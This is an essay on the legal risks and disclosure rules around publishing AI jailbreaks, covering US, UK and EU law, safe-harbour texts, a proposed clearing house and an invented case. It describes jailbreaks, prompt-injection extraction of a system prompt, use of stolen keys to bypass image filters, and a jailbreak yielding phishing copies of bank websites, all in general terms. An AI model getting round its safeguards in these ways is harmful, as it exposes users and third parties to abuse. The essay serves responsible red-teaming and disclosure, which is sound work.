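Breach of contract is probably the easiest claim for a developer to prove. US courts generally enforce online terms if the user had clear notice of them and agreed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, so the tester may have breached the terms before she published anything. But a term against harmful requests doesn't necessarily forbid her to describe the results. The developer would also have difficulty proving its losses from the breach, as it would under an NDA. Anyone who reposts the prompt without having an account hasn't agreed to the terms.

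The tester might also rely on the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard, non-negotiable contracts that forbid customers to publish reviews or assessments of a company's products. A post about how easily a chatbot gives out dangerous information could count as a performance assessment. Nobody seems to have tried this argument in a jailbreak case, and the Act might not protect publication of a working prompt.

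A trade-secret claim under US federal law requires information that is valuable because it is secret and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The claimant must also show that someone acquired the information by improper means or disclosed it in breach of a duty. The statute expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery from its definition of improper means.

In the simplest case, the tester wrote the prompt herself and the developer had never seen it before she posted it, so it would be strange to call it the developer's secret. The developer would have a better claim if the tester had signed an NDA and then published test questions or details of a safeguard classifier, because she would have owed the developer a duty of confidentiality.

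A system prompt could also be a trade secret if the developer keeps it secret. Anthropic, for example, would struggle to bring a trade secret claim over the system prompts it publishes. In 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical for allegedly using prompt injection to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. OpenEvidence also alleged that someone had used a medical professional's identification number to get access. That allegation and the rivalry between the companies make the case quite different from one against a tester who reports a weakness to the public.

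### Court orders to stop publication

A developer that learned of the tester's plans might ask a US court to stop her from publishing. The First Amendment makes such orders hard to get. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and said that any such restraint is strongly presumed unconstitutional.

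A lawsuit can still delay researchers. In August 2008, three MIT students were about to give a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference on weaknesses in Boston's transit cards when the transit authority sued them in *MBTA v. Anderson* (Sellars, *Legal Tactics in Cybersecurity Research*). A judge temporarily barred them from speaking, and they missed the conference, which had already given attendees the slides. Ten days later a second judge let the order lapse because he doubted that the CFAA covered a talk to an audience.

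The strongest precedent for stopping a dangerous post is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A federal judge blocked a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, partly because the possible harm was great and irreversible. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. A judge could reason the same way about a post that gives a detailed method for making a pathogen. An order against a post that says only that a model will provide such a method would be much harder to justify.

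Speech protections are weaker for anyone who has promised confidentiality. In 1991 the Supreme Court allowed a source to sue newspapers that had named him after promising not to, so an NDA can be enforceable even if the information is true and important. A court order against publication becomes less useful once the secret has spread. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, partly because so many people already had it.

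The tester could also face a claim from someone harmed by a criminal who used her prompt. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. A tester who wants a flaw fixed has no such intention, but a caption inviting people to use the prompt against others could be treated as evidence that she does.

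### Material that is illegal whatever the motive

Some model outputs are illegal to possess, even with good intentions. US federal law bans possessing or distributing child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child. There is a very narrow defence for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but no general exception for red-teaming. A tester should therefore not try to elicit this material or keep it as evidence.

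Britain's laws on such images are similarly strict. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether AI models can produce them. An ordinary tester would probably have little protection, since even these organisations need a special scheme to authorise their testing.

The rules on weapons information depend more on intent in the US than in the UK. US law makes it a crime to teach people how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime, or knows that the recipient does. Under section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be an offence, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Academic research can be a reasonable excuse, but a hobbyist with bomb instructions might have more trouble showing one. Deleting the dangerous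 passages and keeping only a description would reduce the legal risk in both countries.

### Export controls on a published technique

The US order against Fable 5 used export controls to limit who could use a model, but that doesn't mean the government can use them against someone who publishes a jailbreak. The main US export rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can read without restriction, such as a document posted on a public website. The rules on hacking tools also exclude certain exchanges of technical information for vulnerability disclosure.

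Publishing a model's dangerous answer carries more legal risk than publishing the prompt that produced it. A separate set of rules covers technical data about weapons, and the State Department has long maintained that people need permission before publishing such data for the first time. In 2013 it told the company Defense Distributed to take down designs for a 3D-printed gun. Years of litigation did not produce a clear constitutional rule. Officials might similarly object if a tester posted a model's instructions for building a controlled weapon. They would have a much weaker case against a role-play prompt that contained no weapons information.

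Privately giving controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States, and an exemption for published information wouldn't cover a private message. A tester who wants a foreign colleague to check a dangerous answer should get legal advice first, or send only the prompt.

### Microsoft's suit over stolen keys

In December 2024, Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia over bypassed AI safeguards. It alleged that a group had stolen access keys from customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, built software that used them to generate prohibited images, and sold this access to others. Microsoft's claims included violations of the CFAA and section 1201, and the court let it seize a website that the group used. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said the images included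 fake sexual pictures of celebrities.

Because the defendants used stolen keys, Microsoft could have sued them for ordinary hacking even if they had never bypassed a content filter. A key shows that a customer has permission to use the service, so someone who uses a stolen one has passed a closed gate in the sense of *Van Buren*. The defendants also put customers at risk of paying for the images or losing their accounts.

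In the simplest case, the tester used her own account and sold nothing. Microsoft's complaint also objected to the filter bypass, so a developer might cite it as a model for pleading such a claim. But a complaint is only one side's argument, and even a judgment for Microsoft would settle little about filter bypasses if the defendants never appeared in court to argue the other side.

### The United Kingdom

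Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. The prosecution doesn't need to prove damage or a bad motive. The Act has no defence for good-faith research, and British courts aren't bound by *Van Buren*, so testers there have less legal protection than testers in the United States.

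A prosecutor could argue that the developer consents to ordinary questions but not to jailbreaks. The tester could reply that she had permission to use the model and that a refusal is program output that doesn't mark any data as off limits. No British court appears to have ruled on these arguments.

Publication carries an extra risk in Britain. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply an article, including electronic data, in the belief that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer-misuse offence. If a tester posts a prompt that makes a model write malware and adds that criminals will probably use it, a prosecutor might treat the prompt as the article and the comment as evidence of the tester's belief. A prompt that only made a bookshop's chatbot reveal the murderer in a novel wouldn't carry this risk.

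The government has been reviewing the Act since 2021. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was working on a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. Testers cannot rely on this defence in court until Parliament passes it. Even then, it might not cover behavioural flaws if it is written for security vulnerabilities, and it might not protect someone who published first if it requires a private report.

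### The European Union

EU countries have to criminalise intentional access to a computer system without right, at least if the person gets past a security measure and the case isn't minor. Each country writes its own offences and exceptions, so testers have to check the law in each one. It is unsettled whether a model's refusal counts as a "security measure", as is the similar question in US law of whether a refusal closes a gate.

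Belgium has one of the clearest protections for researchers. It shields them from prosecution if they act without intent to harm, do no more than necessary, and promptly report the flaw to the organisation responsible and to the national cybersecurity authority. They may not publish the flaw without the authority's agreement. A tester who posted the flaw on X without reporting it would lose the protection, although prosecutors would still have to prove an offence.

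Portugal added a protection in December 2025, also with conditions that include reporting the flaw. The German justice ministry drafted an exemption for security researchers in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed days later and that parliament never passed it. A tester whose work affects several countries can't assume that one country's protection applies in another.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers rather than testers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their digital products to the authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most of the Act's other requirements, including a policy on coordinated disclosure, apply from 11 December 2027.

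How much of this applies to jailbreaks is debatable. The Act mainly covers products such as apps and devices, along with the remote services they depend on. A model that people use only through a website may fall outside it. The reporting duty also applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so a tester's private demonstration wouldn't trigger it. If the tester published the prompt and criminals started using it, the developer of a covered product might have to file its first report within 24 hours. The Act doesn't require the tester to report anything, though she can notify the authorities.

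### The developer's own exposure

A jailbreak report can also increase the legal risk for the developer that receives it. To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. A report makes it harder for the developer to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

US courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is worth taking if

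*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a new filter would cost $200,000 and a successful attack would cause $500 million of damage. If the developer reasonably puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $50,000 and it can justify doing without the filter. If a tester's report raises the estimate to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $500,000, and the same decision looks negligent.

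Courts rarely have such exact figures, and the developer would have other defences. It could argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause of the harm, or that the attacker would have found the same information elsewhere. Courts have also not settled how far ordinary product-liability law applies to a chatbot's answers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but the parties settled before trial.

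Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of such claims keeps some companies from acknowledging reports. They cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. OpenAI later retreated from its support, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. The testimony shows that one company wanted less liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report because it feared liability.

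Ignoring reports would also be a poor legal strategy for a developer. The tester could still prove that she had sent hers. A court can consider what the developer should have known as well as what it knew, and a jury is unlikely to look favorably on a developer that didn't read its safety mailbox. A developer that acknowledged the report, assessed the risk and added a filter would have much better evidence of reasonable care, even if the filter later failed.

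The incentive to say little probably has more effect on what staff put in writing. An engineer might avoid calling a jailbreak critical because a plaintiff's lawyer could later quote the email. If a developer adds a filter after someone is hurt, a US evidence rule generally prevents the injured person from using the filter to prove negligence. But the rule doesn't cover the tester's original report or staff discussions from before the injury.

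A developer can't avoid notice by discouraging private reports. If a tester posts her jailbreak on X and the company's employees discuss it there, a plaintiff can use the post to show what the company knew and when.

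## Writing rules that protect good-faith testers and can be enforced

A developer that wants to hear about jailbreaks before the public does has to make private reporting safer than posting on X. Drafters should therefore decide what testers may do before deciding how to punish them. The usual tool is a safe harbour. Several organisations have published safe harbour wording that drafters can copy, though some of it protects testers less than it seems to.

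### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two separate promises to good-faith researchers.

Under the legal promise, the company will not sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who follows its disclosure policy. In the sample wording, the company also declares the research authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under section 1201, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else takes a tester to court, the company will make it known that the tester acted in good faith.

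The technical promise protects testers' accounts. The company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, to offer an appeal when it restricts an account, and to restore accounts it should not have closed. A tester needs this as well as the legal promise because a company can end her research by closing her account, without going to court.

Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. Much of their other evidence comes from informal discussions with people in the field, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. They also describe an incentive to study milder attacks instead of the ones that matter most, an effect that would not show up in a count of suspended accounts.

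The technical promise is harder to keep, because a tester who asks a model for malware looks like a criminal who does. A university or non-profit could vet researchers in advance, give them access keys that the developer can trace, and take responsibility for any misuse. The developer could also let testers appeal after a suspension. Vetting suits academics but is little use to a hobbyist who stumbles on a jailbreak, and developers might approve only friendly institutions. A programme should offer both vetting and appeals, with a deadline for deciding appeals.

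The drafter must also decide who judges good faith. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that judgment. A company with that power can withdraw protection from a tester whose findings embarrass it.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to model safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre, Appel and others repeated the call for both promises in a 2025 paper, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, and HackerOne endorsed it.

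### What the published texts offer

| Text | Whom it protects | How long findings stay private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longpre and colleagues' sample wording | Anyone doing good-faith research under the policy | An agreed period, usually 90 days |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Good-faith researchers on programmes that adopt it | Each programme decides |
| OpenAI's security bounty rules, November 2025 | People who follow the rules, including those researching model behaviour | Until OpenAI authorises release |
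| EU code of practice | Independent external evaluators | At most 30 business days, with exceptions |
| AEF-1, requirement 5.4 | Nobody, as it binds evaluators | Each evaluator decides |

HackerOne (2026) launched its safe harbour for AI research in January. Its legal chief told CyberScoop that it builds on the Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The safe harbour covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which plainly includes jailbreaks. A company has to opt in, and afterwards only HackerOne's staff can switch the protection off.

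HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* recommends that protection apply automatically to good-faith research, including work done before the tester submits a report. It also recommends that the company not decide alone whether the tester acted in good faith, and not withdraw protection retroactively. These terms are worth copying, but a drafter should also name an arbiter, because HackerOne tells the two sides to look to best practice if they disagree and doesn't name anyone to apply it.

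A company that adopts HackerOne's safe harbour keeps its existing scope, so it could display the badge and still exclude jailbreaks from its programme. Testers would then be unsure whether the safe harbour covers jailbreaks. HackerOne's guidance discusses legal action but not account suspensions. A drafter should add that the safe harbour protects testers from account suspension and applies to out-of-scope flaws.

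OpenAI's rules take precedence over its other agreements if they conflict, which should help a tester whose prompts break the usage policy. But the rules also direct testers to use Bugcrowd for communication about vulnerabilities, while forbidding them to report jailbreaks there. Jailbreaks presumably go to OpenAI's separate form, but testers shouldn't have to guess which rule applies when their protection depends on following the rules.

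The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed promise. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* describes the code as voluntary, with a safety chapter that concerns only the providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may skip this for a model that is as safe as one already assessed. They also promise not to retaliate against the evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. In return, the evaluators must:

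- not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- not intentionally access or misuse confidential user data in violation of EU law, and delete any they come across
- not intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety
- not use findings as threats
- follow the company's published disclosure procedure

That procedure may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. Under the code, publishing on an agreed timetable also isn't a threat. This rule is better than Bugcrowd's points system, which could count a polite notice of a publication date against a tester.

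The promise has two large gaps. It applies to evaluators the company has chosen under published criteria, so a hobbyist with an ordinary account probably gets nothing from it. The exception covers findings whose release would materially increase a systemic risk, and a developer could say that about almost any serious jailbreak. A drafter can narrow the exception by requiring written reasons and applying the longer wait only to the dangerous details.

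Signatories also agree not to train models on evaluators' tests without permission. This helps a tester who withholds some prompts to check whether a fix works, because training on them would invalidate the check. She should still permit training on the prompts in her report, since the developer may need them to repair the flaw.

Requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum standard behind Transluce's disclosure policy, obliges evaluators to have such a policy but doesn't protect them if the developer objects. An NDA also overrides Transluce's own policy, although Transluce promises to follow the policy's spirit where it can. An evaluator should therefore check a contract against its own published policy before signing.

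SecureBio, which also follows AEF-1, goes further on redactions. It withholds hazardous material but does not let developers cut unfavourable findings, and it states whether a redaction affects its conclusions. Any programme could add that last rule to its terms with almost no effort.

### What a developer can't promise

A safe harbour binds only the organisation that gives it. Longpre and colleagues point out that it covers only civil claims, so prosecutors can still bring charges. Written authorisation from the system's owner may help a little, because it would make unauthorised access harder to prove. It would make no difference to a charge of possessing illegal images. Longpre and colleagues want governments to protect testers through legislation or prosecution policy.

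A developer can at least promise not to notify law enforcement, as GitHub does for accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy.

A developer's safe harbour binds only the developer, so other companies need to make their own promises. If the bookshop's assistant runs on a large developer's model, the shop can still ban or sue a customer who jailbreaks the assistant. A cloud platform that hosts a model can likewise close a tester's account under its own terms. A programme should list the websites and services it covers and warn testers that it doesn't protect them elsewhere.

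Passing a report to another affected company can also expose the person who wrote it. GitHub notifies the researcher before sharing details and first gets the other company to commit not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's identity only with written permission. But a warning about a dangerous jailbreak shouldn't wait for lawyers to negotiate that commitment. The developer could send the technique immediately, keep the tester's name private and ask for the commitment at the same time.

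Governments can overrule a developer. When a US government order took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, no safe harbour would have preserved testers' access.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals for developers

A safe harbour may do little for a tester whose NDA forbids her to describe what she found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs that would cover only full prompts and harmful outputs, and would also let testers notify governments and other affected developers.

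The exception for other developers should be easy to accept, but the one for governments is more complicated. Pliny the Liberator withheld a jailbreak because he feared it would lead to bans, and a developer may have the same fear. An NDA could name the public bodies that testers may contact, such as AI safety institutes, and limit what those bodies may do with a report. But it couldn't stop other parts of the government from acting.

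The NDA should also say how much detail a permitted "high-level" account may contain, including whether it may describe the method.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics for severe jailbreaks in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. In biology, they suggest drawing on standards such as BioTIER, which SecureBio uses to decide what to withhold. Attackers could learn from a very detailed rubric which information matters most, and testers might tailor jailbreaks to it. Developers can reduce both problems by publishing the criteria but keeping the test questions private.

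If a developer grades a report itself, the tester should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert. The developer could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and the published statistics would count these overrides. This is a clever compromise because the developer keeps the final decision, but the public can see how often it overrules the expert. It would work less well for a programme that gets three reports a year, because the public could tell very little from one override about whether the grading is fair.

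They also want channels to stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. When channels open only for short contests, a tester who finds a jailbreak at another time may have nowhere to report it. Keeping a channel open costs money, though, mainly because someone competent has to read every report.

### Advice from the UK's security agencies

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute considered that cost in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. They broadly welcomed programmes for reporting ways around AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They hoped these would keep safeguards up to date after a model's release and encourage responsible disclosure. But they warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't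 automatically make a model safer.

They advise the developer to define the scope clearly enough for testers to know what counts as success. It should look for weaknesses and deal with them before inviting outsiders, so that it doesn't pay them to rediscover obvious flaws. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing conversations. The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* similarly recommends giving every report an automatic reference number, which would also help a tester prove later that she had reported a flaw.

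Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, notes that the agencies drew on the institute's experience judging a red-teaming contest and evaluating leading models. The agencies want developers to have mature security management and disclosure processes first, because developers without them may mishandle reports. That is a good reason to postpone a large bounty, but not to refuse reports. Testers will find jailbreaks whether or not the company is ready, and it can start with just a monitored mailbox.

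The agencies left some hard questions for further research, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how open programmes should be, and how companies should cooperate on attacks that work on several models. A single developer can't do much about the last question.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's longer-term answer is an independent clearing house. It would have four functions:

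1. Accept reports all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are.
2. Grade the reports against a standard rubric that the developers help to write, with outside specialists checking the most serious outputs.
3. Notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, set a limited embargo and help the developers share fixes.
4. Help testers publish with credit when the embargo ends, pay them from developers' contributions, and publish figures on jailbreaks and repair times.

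The 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and others had proposed something similar, a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would list known flaws and what developers were doing about them.

Splitting the bounties would cost each developer little. If a jailbreak affected four companies and earned $40,000, each would pay $10,000. But charging only the affected companies would give them a reason to deny that a jailbreak worked on their models. A fixed annual fee based on revenue would remove that incentive and could also cover the clearing house's staff. Developers should commit to paying the fee for several years, so that none can threaten to leave after a bad grade.

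Some developers might refuse to pay the clearing house anything. It would still have to warn them about dangerous jailbreaks, because their users shouldn't suffer for that decision, so non-payers would get the most valuable service free. The clearing house could withhold other benefits, such as shared data for training safeguard classifiers, but a government might eventually have to make the fee compulsory.

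Storage is a more serious problem. A thief who broke into the clearing house could steal working jailbreaks for several companies' models before anyone had fixed them. The safest approach is to delete each prompt once the affected developers have received it and the graders have finished. The clearing house could then keep only the prompt's general class, its rating and, in case of a later dispute, its hash.

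Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearing house to host data for training classifiers, which would mean keeping many prompts for much longer. The clearing house should store that data separately and add a prompt only after the developers have blocked it. Variations of a blocked prompt might still work, so the collection would remain a target.

A government agency could guard these files better than a small non-profit, but it might be tempted to use them, since a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks is useful to intelligence services. It seems better for an independent body to hold the files and delete them quickly, and for specialist institutions to hold any biological outputs that graders still need.

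Identity checks could also keep away testers who work under pseudonyms. The clearing house could accept anonymous reports and check a tester's identity only before paying her or giving her access to shared data.

Developers might resist outside grading because a high rating could damage their reputation or help someone sue them. Gleave's experience at FAR.AI suggests that they do. He and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but contest their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave isn't disinterested, since FAR.AI could plausibly do some of a clearing house's work, but his account fits the developers' incentives.

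Still, developers have reasons to cooperate. They would learn about more jailbreaks before criminals used them, and an outside rating could sometimes help them. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic argued that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. If an independent grader had quickly agreed, the suspension might have been shorter, although the government might not have listened.

Outsiders would still judge a company that refused to join a clearing house. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. A developer that joins can at least see the evidence and respond to it.

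The graders would also need access to models without safeguards, but the EU code already asks signatories to give some external evaluators similar access.

The published figures would need to include some measure of testing effort, or they would make companies look worse for attracting testers. If 2,000 people tested one company's model and reported 40 jailbreaks, while 50 people tested another's and reported 5, the first company would have eight times as many reports but only 2 per 100 testers, compared with 10 per 100 for the second.

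### A model set of rules

A developer can write better rules without waiting for a clearing house. The following version suits a public programme with no NDA and assumes that the developer runs the model on its own servers.

1. Scope. Anyone may test the developer's public models for jailbreaks and other harmful behaviour, using their own accounts. Testers must not attack other users or try to elicit child sexual abuse material. The developer authorises this testing, and will not sue testers or suspend their accounts for doing it in good faith.
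2. Evidence. A report names the model and date, explains how to reproduce the flaw, and gives the number of attempts and successes. Testers stop asking for dangerous details once they have demonstrated the flaw.
3. Notice. Testers send the report to the developer's published address and may also tell other affected developers. An automatic receipt gives the date and a reference number. A member of staff replies within five working days and rates the flaw within fifteen.
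4. Embargo. The finding stays private for six weeks from the receipt. Before that period ends, the developer may ask for up to four more weeks if it explains what it is fixing. The tester may refuse, and the arbiter can then grant the extension if early publication would be exceptionally dangerous.
5. Publication. After the embargo, testers may describe the flaw and the method. They keep working prompts and harmful outputs private if these could help someone cause serious harm. If the method alone would give real help with a weapon capable of mass casualties, it stays private until the arbiter agrees that it no longer would.
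6. Sanctions. A minor slip earns a warning. Publishing something harmful early can cost part or all of the reward, and a serious or repeated breach can bring exclusion for up to a year. Only extortion, sale to criminals or repeated serious breaches justify a permanent ban. A developer that missed its own deadlines may only issue a warning, unless the post created a serious danger.
7. Appeal. The tester sees the evidence and has two weeks to answer it. A named arbiter outside the company then decides within 30 days, gives written reasons, and can restore accounts and rewards. The developer pays the arbiter whatever the result. Except for an urgent suspension to prevent further harm, sanctions wait for the decision.

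The normal six-week embargo contains at most 30 working days, so it fits the EU code's limit. It is also close to CERT/CC's 45 days.

The deadlines in rule 3 matter most for enforcement. If the company's staff can't meet them, it should promise longer ones that they can meet, because under rule 6 the company loses most of its power to punish testers when it breaks its own promises.

### Seventy days without an answer

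In this invented case, a tester finds a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to build convincing copies of banks' websites. It works in 14 of 20 new chats, while a plain request works in one of 20. She sends the full record to the developer's published address and adds that she normally publishes after six weeks. She gets an automatic receipt within a minute, but nobody replies, even after she sends reminders on days 14 and 35.

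On day 70 she publishes the method on her blog but leaves out the prompts and copied websites. The developer's staff notice the post, find her report in the mailbox and accuse her of publishing without permission. They close her account and refuse to consider her for a $2,000 reward.

Under the model rules, she has done nothing wrong. She used her own account, supplied good evidence and wrote to the right address. Her embargo ended on day 42. Even with the longest possible extension, it would have ended on day 70. The arbiter should restore her account and tell the developer to assess the report for a reward in the normal way.

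The result would vary under other rules:

| Rules | Was she free to publish on day 70? |
| --- | --- |
| Model rules | Yes, from the end of day 42 |
| EU code | Probably, if the code covered her, since about 50 business days had passed |
| Transluce's policy | Yes, since its usual limit is 60 days |
| Longpre and colleagues' wording, with the usual 90 days | No, she was 20 days early |
| OpenAI's November 2025 rules | Probably not, because nobody had authorised release |

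The developer's one fair objection is that a skilled criminal could rebuild the tester's prompt from the method and start copying banks' websites that evening, taking money from people who had no part in the dispute. She could have published only the general class of the flaw and still embarrassed the company into reading the reports it receives. A drafter who finds this persuasive could allow the general description from week six and keep the method private until week ten, and the tester would still have complied.

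The answer changes if the jailbreak gives detailed help with a pathogen and the method is enough to recreate it. Rule 5 then forbids her to publish the method however long the developer ignores her. She could instead have announced that the flaw existed and taken the details to CERT/CC. The arbiter would find a breach and could withhold the whole reward or exclude her for up to a year, because the post created a serious danger. But the developer's ten weeks of silence should count in her favour, and losing part of the reward might be enough of a penalty if nobody had misused the method and she took the post down when asked.

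She would also have a weaker case if she had sent the report only to the developer's customer-support address. The embargo starts with a receipt from the published address, so it wouldn't have begun by day 70. The arbiter should then check how easy the correct address was to find. If the developer had hidden it at the bottom of a long policy page, or support staff had told her they would pass the report on, she would deserve at most a warning.
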